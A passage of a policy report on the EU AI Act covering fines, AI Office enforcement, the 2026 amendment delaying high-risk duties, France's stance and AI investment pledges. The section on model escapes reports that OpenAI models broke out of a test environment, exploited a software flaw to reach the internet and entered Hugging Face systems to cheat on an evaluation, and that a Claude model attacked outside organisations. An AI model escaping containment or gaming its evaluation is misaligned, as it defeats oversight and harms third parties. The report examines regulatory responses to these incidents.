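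The fines come to the same amount because Article 101 also caps fines for model suppliers at €15 million or 3 per cent of annual sales, whichever is higher. For Alphabet, 3 per cent is about $12 billion. Article 101 does not set a lower cap for small companies, so a start-up with sales of €1 million could in theory be fined €15 million over a general-purpose model, though the Commission must keep fines proportionate.

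### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026. Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026) said the change made Brussels the world's top AI regulator. The AI Office's model evaluation unit had 36 people at the time, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). That number is more reasonable than it looks, because there are only a handful of companies to supervise, but each of them releases several models a year and knows far more about them than the regulator does.

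The Commission can ask a supplier for information, then demand access to the model and test it, and then require changes or order the supplier to take the model off the market. It can fine a supplier for breaking the rules, giving a misleading answer or refusing access. It must send the supplier its preliminary findings and hear its side before imposing a fine, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

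On 24 August the AI Office sent out its first formal requests for information. Suppliers of models with systemic risk received extra questions about their safety duties, Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, a lawyer whose firm represents model suppliers in the EU, describes the earlier supervision as very cooperative. He thinks the new requests showed that the AI Office now expected companies to have their documents ready. The AI Office also opened channels for complaints and whistleblowers.

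In October the Commission requested information from OpenAI and Anthropic after AI systems from both companies had attacked outside organisations, according to the German news agency report *KI-Angriffe* (dpa-AFX, 2026). Henna Virkkunen confirmed the requests at a summit in Dublin. "Our AI Office has started enforcing these rules", she said, according to *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the website Bot Mutiny's account of a Euronews story. Both companies had already handed over documents voluntarily, but the AI Office found them insufficient.

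By late November the Commission had asked for more information, including about reports that the newest models are becoming technically harder to monitor, as Uuk notes. On 4 December Bloomberg reported that the Commission was preparing formal investigations of OpenAI and Anthropic and could open them that month or in January. A spokesperson said that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" so far and was assessing the replies (Stanciuc 2026, *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*).

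National authorities were further behind. Each member state has to appoint bodies to supervise the market and to approve the inspectors that some high-risk products need. The deadline was 2 August 2025, but in July 2026 the European Parliament and Council acknowledged in *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) that this work was late across the EU. Some authorities were already helping companies prepare. Germany's federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, for instance, explains the requirements in plain terms in *High-risk AI systems*. At a meeting in Brussels in November, member states were still exchanging experiences of market surveillance and applying the bans.

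The delay matters little for the American firm in the example before December 2027. It matters more for the bans and transparency duties that already apply, because a rejected applicant whose emotions were illegally analysed by a company needs an authority that can take up the complaint.

### Whether the Act covers a model that escapes

The Hugging Face incident of July 2026 showed how much can go wrong before a company releases a model. Two OpenAI models, including the company's flagship, Sol, broke out of a secure test environment. Stan reports that they exploited a previously unknown flaw in another company's software to reach the internet and got into Hugging Face's live systems to try to cheat on the evaluation they were undergoing. Anthropic later disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during tests and attacked three organisations.

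Both companies can point to Article 2 of the Act, which excludes "any research, testing or development activity" before a model goes on the market. Testing in real-world conditions is not excluded, but the Act uses that phrase for a company's trials of a system for its intended purpose, and an accidental escape does not easily fit that description. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) raised the question of whether the law covers such models at all, and Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reported that lawyers contest the law's reach.

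People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. Article 55 gives this reading some support because it requires suppliers of models with systemic risk to assess and reduce risks that may stem from a model's development, as well as from its sale and use. That wording would make little sense if the law excluded everything before release. If Sol was already available in Europe when it escaped, OpenAI would find it harder to rely on an exclusion for unreleased models.

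The Commission's reading seems the better one for Article 55, but it is far from certain to hold, because the exclusion is broadly worded and the Hugging Face breach happened before the Commission's powers began. If the Commission imposes a fine, the Court of Justice may have to decide. If the companies win, the EU would have strict rules for releasing a dangerous model but almost none for the months a laboratory spends building and testing it.

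### How far the charge of blind regulation holds

The Act's burden on a small firm depends mostly on what the firm sells. A company with ten employees that makes a shopping chatbot has to support its staff's AI literacy and tell customers they are talking to a machine. If it sells software that ranks job applicants, it has to complete almost the same steps as the American firm with €2 billion in sales. It can fill in a simplified documentation form and scale its quality system to its size, but the Act requires the same "degree of rigour" from everyone. Krishnan's complaint on behalf of entrepreneurs is therefore fair for start-ups in recruitment, credit or education, but greatly exaggerated for most others.

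Small companies can also take on heavy duties without meaning to. Under Article 25, a business counts as the provider of an ordinary AI system if it changes the system's purpose in a way that makes it high-risk. An employer that adapts a general chatbot to rank CVs could therefore take on a software maker's obligations, and few small employers are likely to know this.

The EU has admitted part of the industry's case. Many companies planned to follow technical standards, which turn a vague requirement such as "an appropriate level of accuracy" into something an engineer can measure. Those standards were late, and so was the Commission's guidance on which systems are high-risk. The Act set a deadline of 2 February 2026 for that guidance, but the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) only went out for consultation in May. The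 EU concedes in the preamble to the July amendment that the delays made compliance "heavier than expected". Legislators had asked companies to prepare before the standards and guidance were ready, which was a real failure, though more in how the law was prepared than in its principles.

Critics who want stronger rules object to how the Act identifies dangerous models. LexisNexis' *EU AI Act systemic-risk designations* (2025) explains why the Act's threshold, which is based on training compute, is becoming a poor guide to what a model can do. Developers now get more capability from the same amount of compute. They can also use distillation, which trains a small model on the answers of a large one and gives it some of the same skills with much less compute. The Commission can change the threshold or designate individual models, but it has to notice a model before it can designate it, and the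 same analysis describes the Commission as short of resources.

The Act's most demanding duties for advanced models rest on suppliers' own declarations, as three civil society groups, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and others pointed out in an open letter to EU leaders. According to Uuk, they asked the EU to build the capacity to verify these declarations, for instance on how much computing power a company used or how a model performed in safety tests. They also wanted the Commission to follow its requests for information with evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market.

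The same weakness affects the job-ranking tool, whose maker certifies its own product. Self-assessment keeps costs down for small firms, and requiring an outside inspector would add to the burden American critics complain about. The Commission can introduce outside checks for such tools later without a new law, but it has to consider whether there are enough qualified inspectors.

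## The 2026 amendment that delayed parts of the AI Act

When Macron said in New Delhi that Europe was "not blindly focused on regulation", EU governments were already negotiating a delay to part of the AI Act. Their officials were due to discuss a second draft of the amendment on 18 February, the day before his keynote, according to the Council of the EU's *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus on AI)* (2026). That draft contained the two main dates that became law in July. The draft would have been Macron's best evidence for his claim, but he does not mention it in the transcript.

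### From proposal to law

The push to simplify EU law began before the second Trump administration. In October 2024 European leaders asked for action on two reports about Europe's economy by the former Italian prime ministers Enrico Letta and Mario Draghi. In November they called for a "simplification revolution", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, a Council press release on the website of the EU's diplomatic service (EEAS). The Commission responded with a series of "omnibus" packages, which amend several laws at once. The seventh, of 19 November 2025, dealt with digital law and included the Digital Omnibus on AI.

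The Commission wanted the duties for high-risk systems to begin after it confirmed that technical standards and other support for companies were ready. They would apply six months after confirmation to systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment tools, and twelve months after confirmation to AI built into products. If the Commission never gave its confirmation, the duties would still begin on 2 December 2027 for Annex III systems and 2 August 2028 for AI built into products. The Council of the EU's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a collection of comments from 21 governments, reproduces the plan.

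Most governments that commented liked the extra time but not the flexible date. Germany wrote that a flexible date would prolong uncertainty, and asked for a fixed delay of 12 months. Estonia and Ireland also wanted fixed dates. Cyprus, which chaired the Council in the first half of 2026, replaced the flexible date with fixed dates that gave companies the longest delay the Commission had proposed.

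Denmark noticed that the draft would, as a side effect, have postponed the Commission's deadline for explaining which systems are high-risk, which the Commission had already missed. The final law does not postpone that deadline. Denmark had also asked for companies to have six months with the guidance, which the law does not guarantee.

The Council agreed its position on 13 March, according to the European Parliamentary Research Service's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Parliament adopted its position, which also set fixed dates, on 26 March by 569 votes to 45, with 23 abstentions (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *Artificial Intelligence Act*).

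*AI Omnibus* (Szczepanski, 2026) reported that talks between Parliament and the Council broke down on 28 April over "double compliance", where a manufacturer has to satisfy both the AI Act and an older product safety law for the same product. Parliament's negotiators insisted on removing the overlap. The two sides reached a deal on 7 May after nine hours of talks, according to a Reuters report in the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU Council, Parliament agree to water down AI Act*.

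Under that deal, most of the AI Act no longer applies directly to machinery. A company that makes a factory robot will follow the EU's machinery law instead, and the Commission must add equivalent AI requirements to that law by August 2028. For medical devices, toys and lifts, the Commission can waive individual AI Act duties where the product law already protects people equally well.

Parliament approved the deal on 16 June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, and the Council adopted it on 29 June. The EU published the regulation on 24 July and it entered into force on 27 July, according to A&O Shearman's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Without it, the main high-risk duties would have started six days later. Finland had warned in February that companies needed to know the rules well before August.

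### What changed and what stayed

| Rule | Original date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| High-risk systems on the Annex III list, such as recruitment tools | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk systems embedded in products, such as lifts or toys | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| National test environments ("regulatory sandboxes"), where companies try out AI under an authority's supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
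| Machine-readable marks in AI-generated content, for systems on the market before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |

The marks in the last row let software detect machine-generated images, recordings and text. The Commission proposed giving existing systems until February 2027, and Parliament wanted 2 November 2026, according to Lewis Silkin's *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Belgium and Greece opposed the Commission's six-month delay, and Spain preferred to keep the original date because synthetic content can deceive millions of people, including minors. The compromise gave companies four months, until the beginning of December. Systems that came onto the market after 2 August had to mark their output from the start.

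The amendment did not delay the rules on general-purpose models or the Commission's power to enforce them from August 2026. The bans of February 2025 stayed in force, and the amendment added one on nudification and child sexual abuse material. The requirements that chatbots identify themselves and that users label deepfakes still applied from 2 August 2026. Simmons & Simmons advised companies in *Provisional agreement reached on AI Omnibus package to amend EU AI Act* to prioritise these transparency duties, and Morais Leitão, a Portuguese law firm, called 2 August a key date.

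The amendment delays the requirements for high-risk systems but leaves most of them unchanged. It also gives small mid-caps, the EU's term for companies that have just outgrown the small-business category, some of the relief that small firms already had. They can use a simplified documentation form, and for most breaches their maximum fine is now the lower of the two amounts in the Act. A small mid-cap with a turnover of €100 million that neglects its high-risk duties now risks a fine of up to €3 million, down from €15 million.

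The amendment also reduced the information developers must register when they decide that their product is exempt from the high-risk class although its purpose is on the Annex III list. They must still enter the product in the EU database, but they no longer have to summarise their reasons there or list the countries where they sell it. Italy had objected that authorities need the summary to decide which exemptions to check. Authorities can still ask the developer for the full assessment.

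The amendment strengthened enforcement in one respect. When a company builds an AI system on its own general-purpose model, the AI Office in Brussels now supervises the system as well as the model, with exceptions for areas such as policing, courts and banks. It also supervises AI that is part of a very large online platform. If OpenAI sold its own tool in France for ranking job applicants, the AI Office would supervise the tool instead of a French authority.

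### The job-ranking tool after the delay

The delay could last much longer than 16 months for the American firm that sells French employers a tool for ranking applicants. The AI Act exempts high-risk systems that are on the market before the duties begin, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The EU moved the start of these duties to 2 December 2027, which also moved the cut-off for the exemption. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) explains that one lawful sale before the cut-off covers later copies of the same type and model.

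Suppose the firm sells the first copy in March 2027. Under the original timetable, it would have had to complete all the checks before that sale. Under the amendment, it can sell the same version in 2028 or 2029 without testing it for bias under the Act or signing a declaration of conformity. Private employers that use the tool are also exempt from the Act's high-risk duties, including the duty to tell applicants about it. If the firm first sells it in January 2028, every requirement applies.

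The exemption ends when the firm significantly changes the design. Correcting a spelling mistake in the menu would not count, but replacing the underlying language model probably would. Most software companies update their products often, so few tools are likely to stay exempt for many years. But the rule gives the firm a reason to put off improvements, because a better version would incur the full cost of compliance.

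Applicants for public jobs have a firmer guarantee, because providers and users of high-risk systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if a system's design never changes. The original Act had already set that date.

In the meantime, the ban on inferring applicants' emotions still protects them, as do EU laws on data protection and discrimination. The amendment also lets the firm use sensitive data to look for bias before the deadline, and employers may now do the same. It does not require the firm to look for bias early, so an applicant in 2027 depends largely on the firm choosing to do so.

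### France's record on the AI Act

France has tried to soften the AI Act for much of the law's history. In November 2023, during the final negotiations, France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models, an older name for general-purpose models. Their joint paper, reported by Reuters, proposed that developers follow codes of conduct and publish a description of each model, with no penalties at first. France had a commercial interest because Mistral had started in Paris that year. The negotiators still agreed on binding rules in December. Macron complained in a speech in Toulouse that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented. France accepted the text in February 2024.

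Macron returned to the theme at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025, when he promised simpler rules and said Europe had to "resynchronize with the rest of the world". Vance attacked European regulation from the same stage the next day.

The clearest French request for a delay came at a summit on digital sovereignty in Berlin on 18 November 2025, one day before the Commission published its proposal. Anne Le Hénanff, the French minister for AI and digital affairs, backed a 12-month freeze of the Act's high-risk duties, according to CADE's *France joins Germany in calling for a one-year pause*. *12-month delay for EU AI Act's high-risk regime* (Brandstätter, 2025) also reported that both France and Germany supported the freeze. Le Hénanff said that the Act came with "too many uncertainties". She added that the United States and China were leading and that "we simply cannot afford to hinder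 our companies' ability to innovate", according to a news report on Youboox.

At the same summit, Macron and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz, promised to ease digital rules, according to AFP's *Merz, Macron vow to fight for European digital 'sovereignty'* (2025). Collymore writes in *Macron and Merz are calling for a 12-month delay* that Macron announced the joint call for a delay himself, but the other reports attribute it to his minister. Either way, his government supported a delay three months before New Delhi. Recruitment tools eventually got four months more than France had asked for.

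In comments on the first draft of the Council's text, France was the only government that explicitly wanted to abolish registration for systems whose developers claim an exemption from the high-risk class, according to Agence Europe's *EU27 propose new amendments to omnibus on AI*. Sweden supported abolition in its comments on the second draft, later in February. Most of the others wanted to keep registration in a simpler form, and they prevailed. On AI literacy, though, France sided with Spain, Belgium and Malta, which wanted companies to remain mainly responsible for training their staff.

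The delay was less popular with French politicians outside the government. In the final vote, 57 of the 73 French members of the European Parliament who took part abstained, nine voted against and seven voted in favour, according to HowTheyVote.eu's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence*. Szczepanski reported that the French members of Renew, the liberal group that includes Macron's party, largely abstained. A summary in the Sénat's *Omnibus numérique européen* called the wider digital package a risk to citizens' digital rights.

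The amendment did not change the rules that France resisted in 2023. Those rules are also the basis for the Commission's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic. In November 2026, Macron called for independent public assessments of advanced models, which would mean more supervision of their developers than his government had been willing to accept three years earlier.

### Two readings of the delay

The Commission presents the amendment as a practical fix. In the European Commission's *EU agrees to simplify AI rules to boost innovation* (2026), Henna Virkkunen said that the amendment made innovation easier "without lowering the bar on safety". France Digitale, which represents French start-ups, judged the proposal "generally beneficial" to young companies. On this reading, Europe noticed that its timetable did not work and changed it, as an attentive legislator should.

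There is good evidence that the practical problem was real. Standards, guidance and national authorities were all late, and governments raised these problems in confidential comments as well as in public. The lack of standards also helps explain why the EU delayed the high-risk duties but not those for general-purpose models, whose suppliers already had a code of practice to follow.

Although standards were missing, the EU had a serious alternative to delaying the duties. Austria proposed starting them on time and postponing only the fines. Authorities could then have advised companies or ordered corrections before the standards were ready, and the applicant in the example would have had some protection from August 2026. The drawback was that companies would still have had to guess what vague requirements meant. The late standards also do not explain why the EU permanently removed information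 from the database.

Critics see the amendment as a concession to industry. DW described the rules as "watered-down", and Reuters cited critics who accused Europe of caving in to Big Tech. During the negotiations, Greens/EFA, the Green group in the European Parliament, complained that the conservatives and part of Renew cared more about exempting companies than about banning nudification apps. Renaissance Numérique (2026), a French think tank, objected to the method as well and called the result "simplexification".

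Industry pressure explains much of what the practical reading leaves out. Reuters traces the simplification drive to companies' complaints about overlapping rules and red tape. The machinery exemption addresses that complaint, and the fight over it nearly made the EU miss its August deadline. Companies outside Big Tech also asked for relief. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus and Mistral, publicly asked for a two-year pause. Makers of industrial machines, many of them German, gain more from the machinery exemption than Google or OpenAI do.

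American pressure is a weaker explanation for the amendment. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that EU officials had been in talks with the Trump administration about adjusting the AI Act, so Washington had at least a chance to influence the proposal. However, European leaders had called for simplification before Trump took office, and France had its own reasons for wanting it. The EU also kept the rules that affect the largest American laboratories most and gave the AI Office more power over their products. The amendment was therefore poorly suited to satisfying Washington, and the trade threats continued after it became law.

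The lateness of the standards best explains why the EU needed a delay, but pressure from business better explains the delay's length and the permanent exemptions that accompanied it. Judging by the amendment alone, Macron's claim that Europe is "not blindly focused on regulation" is fair, though his government had argued for the delay partly by saying that the existing law was holding Europe back.

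The delay also makes the EU's next deadline less credible. Companies that prepared for August 2026 paid for work that their competitors could postpone by 16 months, and some will be tempted to wait next time. The governments removed the link between the starting date and the standards, so the duties will begin in December 2027 even if the standards are not ready. If the standards are late again, the EU will have to either enforce rules that companies cannot easily interpret or amend the Act again.

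## Investment in European AI: the figures behind the claim

In New Delhi, Macron cited figures to present Europe as "a space for innovation and investment". The 1,100 French AI start-ups and 90 terawatt-hours of exported electricity are real. The three sums of money (€109 billion for France, €58 billion "in 2025" and €200 billion for Europe) are mostly promises. Building work on the largest project began only in September 2026, seven months after the speech.

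### The French pledge of €109 billion

Macron announced the €109 billion at the Paris summit on 10 February 2025. In the official text of his speech, *Déclaration de M. Emmanuel Macron, président de la République, sur l'intelligence artificielle* (2025), he describes it as French and foreign private investment "for the years to come". Most of it would therefore not come from taxpayers, although Bpifrance, the state investment bank, is a partner in one of the biggest projects.

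Two investors promised about half the money, or more. MGX, an Abu Dhabi investment fund, plans to put €30 billion to €50 billion into a data centre campus, according to Lahaye (2026) in *Follow the money*. The Canadian asset manager Brookfield promised €20 billion.

Ten months after the summit the government had "secured" nearly €90 billion of the total, according to a report in the newspaper La Tribune that Lahaye cites, though this does not mean the money had been spent. The government measures progress by whether a company has found a site. Business France's *9th Summit Press Kit* (2026), which the state investment agency published in June, counts 13 companies that announced data centres in 2025, either in Paris or at Choose France, Macron's annual conference for foreign investors. Eleven of them had at least one site a year later.

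Securing a site is an early step, as the MGX project shows. MGX, Bpifrance, Mistral and the American chip designer Nvidia are building Campus AI at Fouju, south-east of Paris. In January 2026 they signed a contract with the grid operator RTE for 240 megawatts of power by the end of 2027 and 700 before the end of 2029 (RTE, 2026). The local authority's *Calendrier du projet Campus IA* (Brie des Rivières et Châteaux, 2026) gives the dates of the later steps. Archaeologists began digging on 15 hectares in May, the environmental permits arrived in July and the building permit on 28 August. Work on the first phase started in September and should finish in early 2028. Business France had already described the campus as "under construction" on 1 June.

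The sums attached to Campus AI are also smaller than the pledge. RCR Wireless' *AI campus initiative unites MGX, Nvidia and French partners* puts the Fouju project at €8.5 billion. The partners have since announced a second site, which Business France values at about €7.5 billion. Gulf Today's *MGX, Mistral and Bpifrance scale Campus AI to 3GW across France* (2026) describes the second site as doubling their initial investment. Together, the two sites come to roughly half of the lowest figure for MGX's pledge. The contracts builders have won are smaller still. The French construction group Eiffage won one worth about €140 million for a substation and other works at Fouju, according to Switchgear Magazine.

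In 2025, the cloud company Fluidstack pledged €10 billion for a supercomputing centre but later abandoned it, according to Energy Connects' *Macron’s G7 Legacy Hangs on Fickle AI Funding and Data Centers* (2026), a Bloomberg report. But Brookfield raised its own pledge by €10 billion in June 2026.

Macron's 58 billion "in 2025" probably counts announcements as well. The *Global Investment Trends Monitor*, published in January 2026 by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development agency, records $69 billion of foreign data centre projects announced in France in the first three quarters of 2025. That was worth a little under €60 billion at the time, close to Macron's figure, though the match may be a coincidence. UNCTAD treats such announcements as a record of investors' intentions. Foreign companies are very unlikely to have spent €58 billion on French AI that year, because UNCTAD estimates total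 foreign direct investment into France, across all industries, at $39 billion. MGX and Brookfield account for almost $60 billion of the $69 billion, so if Macron's 58 billion comes from this source, it is largely the same money as the €109 billion.

Other counts differ. Trendeo, a French firm that tracks investment projects, counted €67 billion of data centre investment in 2025, tied to only 2,800 jobs (Montor, 2026, *Data centers*).

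### SoftBank and the other pledges of 2026

The largest pledge to invest in France came after the New Delhi summit. On 30 May 2026 SoftBank Group (2026), the Japanese technology investor, promised up to €75 billion for data centres with a capacity of 5 gigawatts (GW). Developers measure a data centre's capacity by the electrical power it can draw, and one gigawatt is roughly the output of a nuclear reactor. SoftBank plans to spend €45 billion by 2031 on a first phase of 3.1 GW in northern France, at Dunkirk, Bosquel and Bouchain. SoftBank Group also announced that day that a joint venture it controls had won the right to build 1 GW of this at Bosquel. Business France expects the first phase to create 900 permanent operating jobs, or one for every €50 million of planned spending.

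Business France put the total for announcements across all industries at the June 2026 Choose France conference at €93 billion. *France attracted over EUR110 billion in AI and data center pledges* (Chang, 2026) reports a higher figure for AI and data centres alone. The difference seems to come from SoftBank's pledge. Chang included the full €75 billion, while the official total is consistent only with the €45 billion first phase.

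The government also re-announces old projects. At a second Choose France event in November, for French companies, it announced 273 projects worth €42.5 billion. Le Monde Informatique's *Choose France* (2026) reports that only 81 of them, worth €14.9 billion, were new. Adding the headline totals from successive conferences would therefore count some investments two or three times.

| Project | Promised | Position by late 2026 |
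|---|---|---|
| MGX and partners, Fouju and a second site | €30–50 billion | Building work at Fouju since September; first phase due in early 2028 |
| Brookfield, Cambrai and Escaudain | €20 billion, raised to as much as €30 billion | Both sites chosen |
| Fluidstack | €10 billion | Abandoned |
| SoftBank, three sites in the north | Up to €75 billion, including €45 billion by 2031 | Sites chosen; financing uncertain |
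| OpCore, Montereau | About €4 billion | Planned on the site of a former power station |
| Orange and Morrison | €3 billion | Joint venture announced in November |

The OpCore project depends on exclusive negotiations with EDF, the state electricity company, which owns the land. SoftBank has promised to finance AI projects in several countries, and Bloomberg called its ability to raise the funds an "unknown". Bloomberg also pointed to the 2027 presidential election, in which Macron cannot stand, and his successor may have different priorities.

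### The €200 billion for Europe

European Commission president Ursula von der Leyen announced the European figure in Paris on 11 February 2025. A group of companies and investors had said they would put €150 billion into European AI over five years, and the Commission wanted to add €50 billion. Lahaye names the American funds KKR and Blackstone among those that said they would take part. The Commission's share included €20 billion for "gigafactories", very large data centres for training advanced models. The first public money was to come from existing EU programmes.

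Von der Leyen said she aimed to "mobilise" €200 billion, but Macron told the summit in New Delhi that Europe had "committed" it, which overstates the plan. The European total is also harder to check than the French one, which began as a list of sites with named owners. An investor who builds in France could be counted in both totals. For example, the fund manager Ardian and its data centre company Verne plan to spend up to €5 billion on what they call an "AI Gigafactory" near Paris, and expect about half of its capacity to be ready by 2030.

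### Start-ups and electricity

Business France counts "more than 1,000" start-ups that specialise in AI, so Macron's 1,100 is plausible. The number depends on what qualifies as an AI company, and it does not reflect company size. Funding is more informative. French AI start-ups raised €2.6 billion in 2025, according to Financial Afrik, and Mistral alone raised €1.7 billion that September. If the total includes Mistral's round, the other thousand or so companies shared about €900 million. France has attracted far more in pledges for data centres than in funding for the companies expected to use them.

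The 90 terawatt-hours (TWh) are genuine exports, and the figure has been stable. Macron had used the same number in Paris for 2024. Dividing it by the 8,760 hours in a year gives the size of the data centres that this electricity could supply around the clock:

90 TWh ÷ 8,760 hours ≈ 10.3 GW

SoftBank's 5 GW would use almost half of that if the data centres ran at full power all year, and Campus AI's planned 3 GW would use more than a quarter. Breizh-Info's *Centres de donnée Data centers* (2026) cites figures from the Shift Project, a French think tank on energy and climate, showing that planned projects in France grew from 5 GW at the end of 2024 to nearly 21 GW in October 2026. French companies lead only 9 per cent of the reserved capacity. Many of these projects will never open, and data centres rarely draw their maximum power, so 21 GW is an upper limit.

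The Shift Project, a think tank, calls betting on France's present electricity surplus very risky in *Déploiement actuel et à venir des centres de données en France* (2026). In its high scenario, data centres would consume 80 TWh in 2035, twice as much as all French transport after electrification. The surplus could disappear by then, as cars, heating and factories switch from fossil fuels to electricity. An annual surplus also does not guarantee power at every hour or an available grid connection in every region. France already exports the surplus, which earns money and replaces electricity from coal and gas in neighbouring countries.

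### Comparison with the United States and China

UNCTAD ranks France first in the world for foreign investment in data centres in the first three quarters of 2025, with $69 billion against $29 billion for the United States. The ranking makes France look stronger against the United States than it is, because it excludes domestic projects, such as those by Amazon or Microsoft in Virginia, and most American data centres belong to American companies.

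Macron told the Paris summit that €109 billion was "at the right scale" next to the American announcements, given the relative sizes of the two countries. This is fair as a comparison of promises. The American economy is about nine times as large as the French one, so an equivalent American pledge would be around $1 trillion, double Stargate's $500 billion. Five American companies had committed close to that amount to very large data centres by 2025, according to an estimate by the rating agency Moody's that Lahaye cites. But those companies already have vast revenues and data centres in operation, whereas France was relying on a few foreign investors to start building.

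Europe is much further behind in computing power already in operation. In February 2025 it had about 4 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing power, according to a policy paper by the Groupe d'études géopolitiques (2025), a French research group. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Rahman, Sanders and Heim, 2025), which covers about 500 large AI computing clusters worldwide, puts the American share of their total performance at about 75 per cent and the Chinese share at 15 per cent. The data cover only a minority of the world's capacity, and Chinese owners disclose little, so the American lead over China is less certain than the American lead over Europe. Both estimates predate the building work at Fouju, but that campus will not open before 2028, so it cannot have changed Europe's share yet.

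The United States has a similar lead in private investment in AI companies. Stanford University's *AI Index Report 2025* counted $109 billion in the United States in 2024 and $9 billion in China. The American total for that one year is about as much as France hoped to attract over many years. The Chinese figure leaves out most state funding and much of what large companies spend on their own laboratories, so it understates China's investment in AI.

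### Whether European rules keep investors away

The French pledges came after the AI Act became law in 2024, but this gives Macron's supporters only weak evidence that regulation does no harm, because the Act hardly affects data centres. A company does not become the provider of an AI model or a high-risk system just by owning the building and renting out the chips. Its delays come from planning law, environmental law and the electricity grid. Investors told the French Sénat that their main handicap was slow procedure, with building and environmental permits taking two to three years and a grid connection five to seven.

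France has responded by cutting procedure. It offers fast-track grid connections at five sites by 2028 or 2029, and a law of May 2026 lets large data centres skip some planning steps. In its announcement, SoftBank, the largest investor in French AI, praises the country's grid infrastructure, industrial land, engineers and political commitment. France's economy minister also cites fast-tracked procedures. Neither mentions safety rules as an attraction, though Macron argued that "safe spaces win in the long run".

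A British case also suggests that the AI Act matters less than energy for this kind of investment. OpenAI paused a data centre project in the United Kingdom in April 2026, blaming energy costs and regulation, according to the Bloomberg report. Britain is outside the EU and has no equivalent of the Act.

The AI Act is more likely to affect start-ups. The best evidence on them concerns the GDPR, the older data protection law, which has applied since May 2018, long enough for economists to study it.

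*The Short-Run Effects of GDPR on Technology Venture Investment* (Jia, Jin and Wagman, 2018) compared venture capital deals in the EU and the United States before and after the GDPR took effect. The method assumes that investment in both places would have moved in parallel without the law, so that any new gap is the law's effect. The study found 17.6 per cent fewer deals a week in the EU, relative to the United States, and 39.6 per cent less money in the average deal. It covers only the first few months, when uncertainty was greatest. The method can also exaggerate the damage. An investor who moves €1 million from Berlin to Boston widens the gap by €2 million, because the European figure falls and the American one rises.

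*GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler, Kummer and Waldfogel, 2022) tracked 4.1 million apps in Google's app store from 2016 to 2019. About a third of the available apps left the market because of the GDPR, and the number of new ones fell by half. Many of the apps that left had few users, and some may have deserved to go because they misused data. The fall in new apps is more worrying, because nobody can predict which obscure app will become popular. But the store is global, so the researchers had no unregulated apps for comparison and relied mainly on the timing of the changes.

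The GDPR also seems to have helped big companies at first. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) tracked which outside technology firms more than 27,000 websites used for services such as advertising and visitor statistics. After the law took effect, websites cut the number of such firms they used by 15 per cent, and the market became 17 per cent more concentrated, mostly to Google's benefit. This supports Kratsios's argument that regulation entrenches incumbents, but the number of firms per website returned to its earlier level by the end of 2018, so part of the effect was temporary.

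Together, these studies are strong evidence that European digital rules have economic costs. They support the American complaint about small companies more strongly than anything Macron said rebuts it. None of them measures what people gained from the GDPR, such as control over their data, so they do not show whether the law was worth its economic costs.

### Capital, fragmented markets and energy

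Even so, regulation is too small a factor to explain the gap between Europe and the United States. Mario Draghi's 2024 report on European competitiveness found that the EU raises 5 per cent of the world's venture capital, against 52 per cent for the United States and 40 per cent for China. If the GDPR had the full effect that Jia, Jin and Wagman estimated, and that effect never faded, fewer and smaller deals would together have cut European venture investment by about half. Reversing that cut would raise the European share to around 10 per cent, still only a fifth of the American share.

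The shortage of capital is worst for companies that have outgrown their first investors and need hundreds of millions. Draghi found that nearly 30 per cent of the European start-ups that reached a value of $1 billion between 2008 and 2021 moved their headquarters abroad, mostly to the United States. The AI Act cannot explain that pattern, because the Commission did not propose it until April 2021.

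For *At the Paris AI summit, the tech world asks*, Walt (2025) interviewed founders and investors for Fortune, and they gave a mixture of reasons. Nicolas Miailhe, co-founder of the Paris start-up PRISM Eval, said that Europeans were good at research but lacked "capitalistic firepower". Others mentioned high taxes, fear of financial risk and universities that seldom encourage students to start companies. Several blamed EU regulation, including the AI Act, or said that it made founders believe their growth had limits. These are opinions from people at a summit, some of whom would profit from lighter rules, but a founder who expects limits may well go elsewhere even if the expectation is wrong.

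They also complained about financial rules that differ across 27 countries. A start-up in Lyon that wants customers in Germany and Poland has to deal with separate tax, employment and company law in each, while one in Texas can sell across the United States under far more uniform conditions. A common EU regulation can help with this. Without the AI Act, the same start-up might have faced several national AI laws with different definitions of high risk.

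Energy is another handicap for most of Europe. Draghi found that companies there paid two to three times as much for electricity as their American competitors. France is better placed than its neighbours because of its nuclear power stations, which explains why the data centre money went there and why Macron talked about electricity in a speech on AI.

### What research can show about the AI Act so far

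Nobody can yet measure how the AI Act's main duties affect investment, because the high-risk duties don't start until December 2027 and the Commission could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August 2026.

The Act could still have discouraged investors before then. A fund deciding in 2024 whether to back a recruitment start-up would have considered the law's future costs, and some founders may have chosen London or New York because of them. But investment in AI rose sharply almost everywhere after the release of ChatGPT in late 2022. European funding could therefore have risen after 2024 even if the Act deterred some investors. The gap with the United States could also have grown without the Act, since the largest American laboratories were raising huge sums for reasons unrelated to Europe.

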